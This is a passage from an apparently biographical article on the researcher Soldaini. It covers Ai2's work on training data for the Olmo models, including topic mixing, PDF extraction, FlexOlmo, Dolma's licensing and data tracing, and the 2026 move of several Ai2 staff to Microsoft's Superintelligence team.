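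They then looked for the best proportions. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixes of topics, fitted a statistical model to predict the results of any mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted results. They did the same for formats and combined the two mixes. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on data in the new proportions and compared their average accuracy on nine tests.

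| How the team chose pages | Original proportions | New topic and format proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules and deduplication only | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| DCLM classifier | 55.1% | 56.1% |

The search targeted only two of the nine tests, but the largest gain in the first row, from 62.2% to 69.7%, was on a set of easy science questions outside those two. This suggests the new mix was better in general, though the score on a test of social reasoning fell slightly.

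The FineWeb-Edu classifier rates pages by educational value, and filtering with it changes the proportions of topics and formats in the data. Wettig and colleagues found that those proportions alone accounted for up to 84% of the classifier's benefit, which is good evidence for the argument in *AboutMe* that quality filters partly select for topic. The DCLM classifier's proportions accounted for considerably less of its benefit, so it must also detect something else. It selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

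### Recovering text from PDFs

Many research papers exist only as PDFs, whose columns, captions and footnotes cause the problems PaperMage was meant to solve. Jake Poznanski and colleagues, including Lo and Soldaini, took a different approach with olmOCR, which uses a single model instead of combining several. The model takes an image of the page, along with text and positions extracted from the file, and writes out the contents, including tables and equations.

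The researchers made olmOCR by training an existing vision-language model on nearly 260,000 PDF pages. Converting a million pages costs less than $190, 1/32 of the price of using GPT-4o, according to *olmOCR* (2025). Its successor, *olmOCR 2* (2025), came out in October and was trained using automatic tests of its output.

For Olmo 3, the team collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites. After conversion and filtering, 108 million were left. This time it was feasible to use language models to look for personal data. One model checked the first page for sensitive details, and another identified the type of document, because an employer's name is normal in a conference paper but private in a bank statement. The team removed the 4.9% of checked documents that contained such details and were not meant for the public.

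### The data for Olmo 3

Ai2 announced the Olmo 3 models on November 20, 2025. The table compares the size of their pretraining data with that of the earlier generations, in billions of tokens. Models split text into tokens differently, so small differences in these counts mean little.

| Type of text | Dolma | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 2,479 | 3,710 | 4,510 |
| Code | 411 | 83 | 409 |
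| Research papers and other academic PDFs | 70 | 79 | 856 |
| Math web pages and proofs | – | 24 | 152 |
| Reddit | 89 | – | – |
| Books | 6 | – | – |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 3,059 | 3,900 | 5,930 |

Academic text grew about elevenfold, nearly all of it through olmOCR. The PDFs also supplied long documents, including 22.3 million with more than 8,000 tokens. After 100 billion tokens of mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues used these documents in a third stage of training to teach the model to work with long texts. Olmo 3 can take in about 65,000 tokens at once, while OLMo 2 trained on sequences of 4,096.

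Deduplication became much more thorough. Removing exact copies reduced the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. A second step removed near-copies, leaving 9.8 billion. It found them using Jaccard similarity, the measure QuickUMLS applies to misspelled medical terms. A third step deleted long passages repeated across documents but kept at least one copy of each.

After removing the repeats, the team sorted the pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics, without using its formats, and ranked the pages within each topic with a quality classifier. They included the best pages in the training data up to seven times and left out the worst. They again trained many tiny models on different mixes to set each topic's share. The resulting mix had far more science and software than the web at large. In a trial with one-billion-parameter models, it improved predictions of the right answer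 on 41 of 54 tasks, and none of the other 13 got much worse.

This partly answers the criticism in *AboutMe*, although the stated aim was finer control over the mix. The classifier now ranks fashion pages against other fashion pages, so it can no longer remove most of a topic because it scores another topic higher. But the team chose each topic's share of the data to improve test scores, and knowledge of science raises those scores more than knowledge of fashion. Rules on length, symbols and repetition also still remove some pages before the sorting, so those pages are never ranked within their topic. Sorting by topic also doesn't help an Asian site that loses pages to the language filter.

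In Ai2's own evaluation, the Olmo 3 base models beat all other fully open ones and came close to some of the best open-weight models of similar size, including Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3.

### Awards

At its 2024 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics gave *Dolma* a best resource paper award and *OLMo*, the paper on the project's first model, the best theme paper award. Large teams wrote both papers, and *Dolma* has 36 authors.

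## Public positions on openness and AI harms, and the move to Microsoft

Soldaini's public case for openness starts from how little most developers reveal. In the abstract for a seminar on Olmo they gave at the University of Edinburgh in July 2024, they welcomed the many new open models but complained that fewer and fewer developers disclose how they make them, including the training text, the training method and the energy consumed. A company can let anyone download a model's weights without revealing any of this, so more open-weight models do not solve the problem.

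Soldaini also wrote the August 2023 post on Ai2's blog that introduced Dolma, explained the choice of sources and filters, and set out the conditions for using the data. Most of Soldaini's other writing on these subjects is in papers with several authors, sometimes dozens, whose arguments are not necessarily Soldaini's own views.

Soldaini promised in the Edinburgh abstract to discuss the project's ethical and legal side. They took no position there on regulation, catastrophic risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Their co-written papers on harm deal with surveillance, toxic text and the exclusion of minority groups.

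### What outsiders can do with training data

When Ai2 announced Olmo 3, it promised that users could trace the model's behavior back to its training data. It had released a tool for this, OLMoTrace, in April 2025. The tool searches the training data for passages that match a model's answer word for word and shows the user the documents that contain them. If the model gives a wrong date, the user can check whether a training document contains the same mistake.

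A match doesn't prove that the model learned the date from that document, since the same sentence may appear on thousands of pages. The tool also misses documents that make the same claim in other words. But without the training data, nobody outside the developer could search at all.

Access to the data also lets outsiders check it for leaked test questions, as the Dolma team did with its own data. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the task.

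Ai2 wrote in November 2026 that its open releases had helped independent researchers find unintended behavior and gaps in medical knowledge, trace the origins of models' reasoning, and detect the reuse of human-written text. Ai2 has an interest in making this case. Its list also does not identify which findings required the training data rather than only the weights, and only those findings support releasing data as well as weights.

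The best evidence for reproducibility comes from Google, which repeated the training run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with its own software and chips, as Ai2 reported in October 2026. Repeating a run on a different system is a demanding test of whether a published recipe is complete. University groups can search a dataset or test a finished model, but few can afford to train one that size from scratch.

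### Copyright and the Common Pile

Much of the text on the web is copyrighted, and developers often train models on it without paying the writers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) cites an estimate that paying them, even at low wage rates, would cost billions of dollars.

Releasing training data adds to a developer's legal risk. Publishing the data means distributing copies of other people's work, which is a separate act from training on it, so a court could allow the training and still object to the distribution. Publication also shows rights holders which of their works the developer used. Keeping the data secret avoids both problems, so developers have a reason to disclose less even if they have nothing else to hide.

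Soldaini is one of many co-authors on the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte dataset from 30 sources that tries to remove the objection by using only text in the public domain or under an open license. To test whether this was enough to train a useful model, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation.

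Those Llama models date from 2023, and developers have since trained small models on many times more text. The result shows that openly licensed text can produce a competent model, but not that there is enough of it to match the best current ones. License labels can also be wrong. Someone may upload a book they don't own and mark it as free to use, and a dataset builder who relies on the label will include it. Openly licensed text can also raise privacy problems, since a page may contain somebody's name and address.

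### Private data and FlexOlmo

Dolma's filters missed names and home addresses. Soldaini's launch post pointed to a form that people could use to ask Ai2 to remove their personal data from the dataset. Ai2 could correct its own copy, but it could not delete the text from copies that others had already downloaded or from models they had already trained.

*FlexOlmo* (2025), by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, including Soldaini, offers a way to train on data that its owner never shares. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. It works as follows:

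1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public data and gives a copy to each data owner.
2. Each owner trains a new expert on their private data. The public expert stays fixed during this training, so every new expert learns to work with the same partner.
3. The owners send back their trained experts and keep the data. The developer combines the experts into one model without training them together.
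4. An owner who later wants to withdraw asks the developer to remove their expert, and the rest of the model keeps working.

In an ordinary model, every training document can influence all the parameters, so the only sure way to remove a document's effect is to retrain the model without it. FlexOlmo keeps each owner's contribution separate.

The researchers tested models of up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the independently trained experts improved the public model's average score by a relative 41%. FlexOlmo also beat earlier methods of merging models by 10.1% on average. The researchers assembled stand-ins for real private datasets, so the study does not show how many hospitals or publishers would agree to take part.

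FlexOlmo gives up some of what Soldaini argued for in Edinburgh. Outsiders can't search an owner's private documents, so they can't trace an answer to them or check them for test questions. The owner also takes some risk, because an expert trained on the documents can memorize and repeat passages. The method makes most sense for data that would otherwise stay out of a model.

### Dolma's license and the problem of misuse

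Ai2 first released Dolma under its own ImpACT license, which classed it as a medium-risk release. Under the terms in Soldaini's post, users had to give their contact details and explain what they wanted the data for. They also had to tell Ai2 about anything they derived from it and pass on the same restrictions to their own users. The license banned uses such as military surveillance and generating disinformation.

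In April 2024 Ai2 moved Dolma to the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-BY), which lets people use, share and adapt a database for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they credit the source. The license covers the collection as a whole and gives users no rights to the individual texts beyond those Ai2 had. The change made Dolma easier to use but did not resolve the copyright problem.

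The change also removed the list of prohibited uses, which would have been hard to enforce. Someone planning a disinformation campaign is unlikely to fill in a form honestly, and Ai2 would have had trouble detecting how people used the data after downloading it. But the old terms could restrain companies and universities that care about complying with licenses. Most of Dolma's text was already available from Common Crawl and other public sources, though Dolma saves a would-be misuser the work of cleaning it.

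Developers can also try to limit what a model learns from risky text. The usual method is to delete the text, as the Dolma team did with sentences its classifiers rated toxic. But a model that has never read insults may be bad at recognizing them, which would make it less useful for moderating a forum. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), by Wang, Finlayson, Soldaini and two others, proposes a different approach.

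Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every token. Their method, called SLUNG, has the model read high-risk tokens without rewarding it for predicting them, but still rewards it for predicting the harmless text that follows. If a calm reply follows an insult, for example, the model has to make sense of the insult to predict the reply.

Models trained this way got better at recognizing toxic content, and their responses did not become more toxic. The method depends on a classifier correctly labeling the risky tokens in advance. It also protects only the users of a model trained with it, because anyone who downloads the underlying text can train on it in the ordinary way.

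### Surveillance and participation

Soldaini has also co-written research on how other people use AI. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Kalluri, Agnew and four colleagues, including Soldaini, studied how often research on analyzing images ends up in surveillance patents.

The group collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They closely read a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents to find out what kind of data each technology extracts. In 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents, the technology extracted data about people. Many of the documents did not mention this directly and referred to people simply as "objects".

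For the full collection, they identified patents that enable surveillance and traced them to the papers those patents cite. The number of papers linked to such patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. The conference also grew greatly over that period, so part of the increase reflects the field's growth.

A citation in a patent shows that the inventors considered the research relevant, but companies never build many of the things they patent. "Data about people" is also broad enough to include both detecting pedestrians and tracking protesters. The evidence is stronger for the group's more general claim that analyzing people is normal across the field and not confined to a few companies. An engineer who improves a general method for detecting objects may be helping surveillance without having chosen to.

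*Queer In AI* (2023) is a case study of a decentralized organization that supports queer people working in AI, written by dozens of its organizers, including Soldaini. The organization runs its own programs, such as help with the cost of applying to graduate school, and presses conferences and publishers to change their practices. The authors argue that groups like this can give people a say in AI that they would not get from being consulted on a single research project. They also describe where the organization has fallen short of its principles. Because insiders wrote it, the study is more useful for learning how the group works than for judging its effects.

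### The move to Microsoft

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Later that month, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him, along with Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a co-leader of Olmo; Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's work on models that handle images as well as text; and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer.

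In May GeekWire reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including six it had newly identified: Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Ai2 confirmed that the six had left, and a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that they had joined the company's Superintelligence team. They would work on the team's core mission and on post-training, the tuning of a model after pretraining. Soldaini's best-known work at Ai2 was on pretraining, but the spokesperson did not describe anyone's individual job.

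Microsoft had formed the team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, partly to rely less on OpenAI's models. By August 2026 Farhadi was leading the team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

Money was one cause of the departures. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." The board had to decide whether donations were best spent trying to keep up with companies that spend billions on computing. Hilf also said that Farhadi wanted to do research at that scale.

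Ai2's funding was also changing. Its main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on instructions left by Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started Ai2. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that Ai2's programs were fully funded for 2026, but that the foundation was replacing a general annual budget with funding for individual proposals. They expected it to favor practical applications over building open foundation models, large general-purpose models that other systems are built on. A spokesperson for the foundation replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its strategy.

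These explanations fit people whose work was building large models, but they apply to the group as a whole. The reports do not quote Soldaini or say why they personally decided to move, so it would be a guess to read the move as a change of mind about openness.

In June 2026 Microsoft AI published *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a new reasoning model. It credits the work to "The Microsoft AI Team" as a whole, so it does not show whether Soldaini contributed. The report came out a month after the news of their move, so much of the work probably predates their arrival. It cites the OLMo 2 report and *Olmix*, a 2026 paper on choosing the proportions of different data, both of which Soldaini co-wrote at Ai2.

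The report shows how Microsoft AI's data practices differ from those of Ai2, Soldaini's previous employer. Microsoft AI pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, about five times as many as in the Olmo 3 mix. The text came from public and licensed sources, including web pages, books, code and academic papers. The company processed all of it in-house and used no open training datasets, which rules out Dolma. It also avoided text written by language models, while Ai2 used large amounts of synthetic math to train OLMo 2.

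Microsoft AI also tests its choices differently from the Dolma team, which relied on models of about one billion parameters. It compares each proposed change with its current method at several model sizes, because an improvement often shrinks as models grow. It then estimates how much more computation the current method would need to match the changed method's performance. This approach is more reliable but requires training many more models.

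The company describes its methods in over 100 pages and says it hopes to encourage transparency. These pages answer some of the questions Soldaini raised in Edinburgh about how developers train their models. But outsiders would need the data itself to search for a copied passage or a leaked test question, and a company that licenses text from others may not be free to republish it.

### Ai2 after the departures

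Ai2 described the losses to GeekWire as "a small number of departures" and said its mission had not changed. Those who left included both of Olmo's data leads and its training lead. Noah Smith, who had advised the project since its early days, stayed. He leads a $152 million program, funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to build open models for science. Ai2 cited the program's new computing cluster as a sign of progress.

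Ai2 reported that the next Olmo model was in pretraining by October. It is a mixture-of-experts model that replaces some transformer layers with recurrent ones, which keep a compact running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. In an earlier experiment, a model with this mix of layers matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. That saving could matter a great deal to Ai2, which has limited money.

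On November 30, 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five small research models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 released the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate versions, saved at regular points during training. Researchers can use these versions to find when a model acquires an ability, or restart training from one with different data and compare the results.

Olmicro also makes it cheaper to repeat a training run. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight high-end chips, which many university groups could manage. The largest model takes about a week on 16 such machines. It scored 56.5 on Ai2's own set of tests, almost matching the 56.7 scored by SmolLM3, a slightly larger open model trained on more than twice as many tokens.

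Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging for researchers who can only run small experiments, although the largest model, at 2.7 billion parameters, is still far smaller than the leading models.
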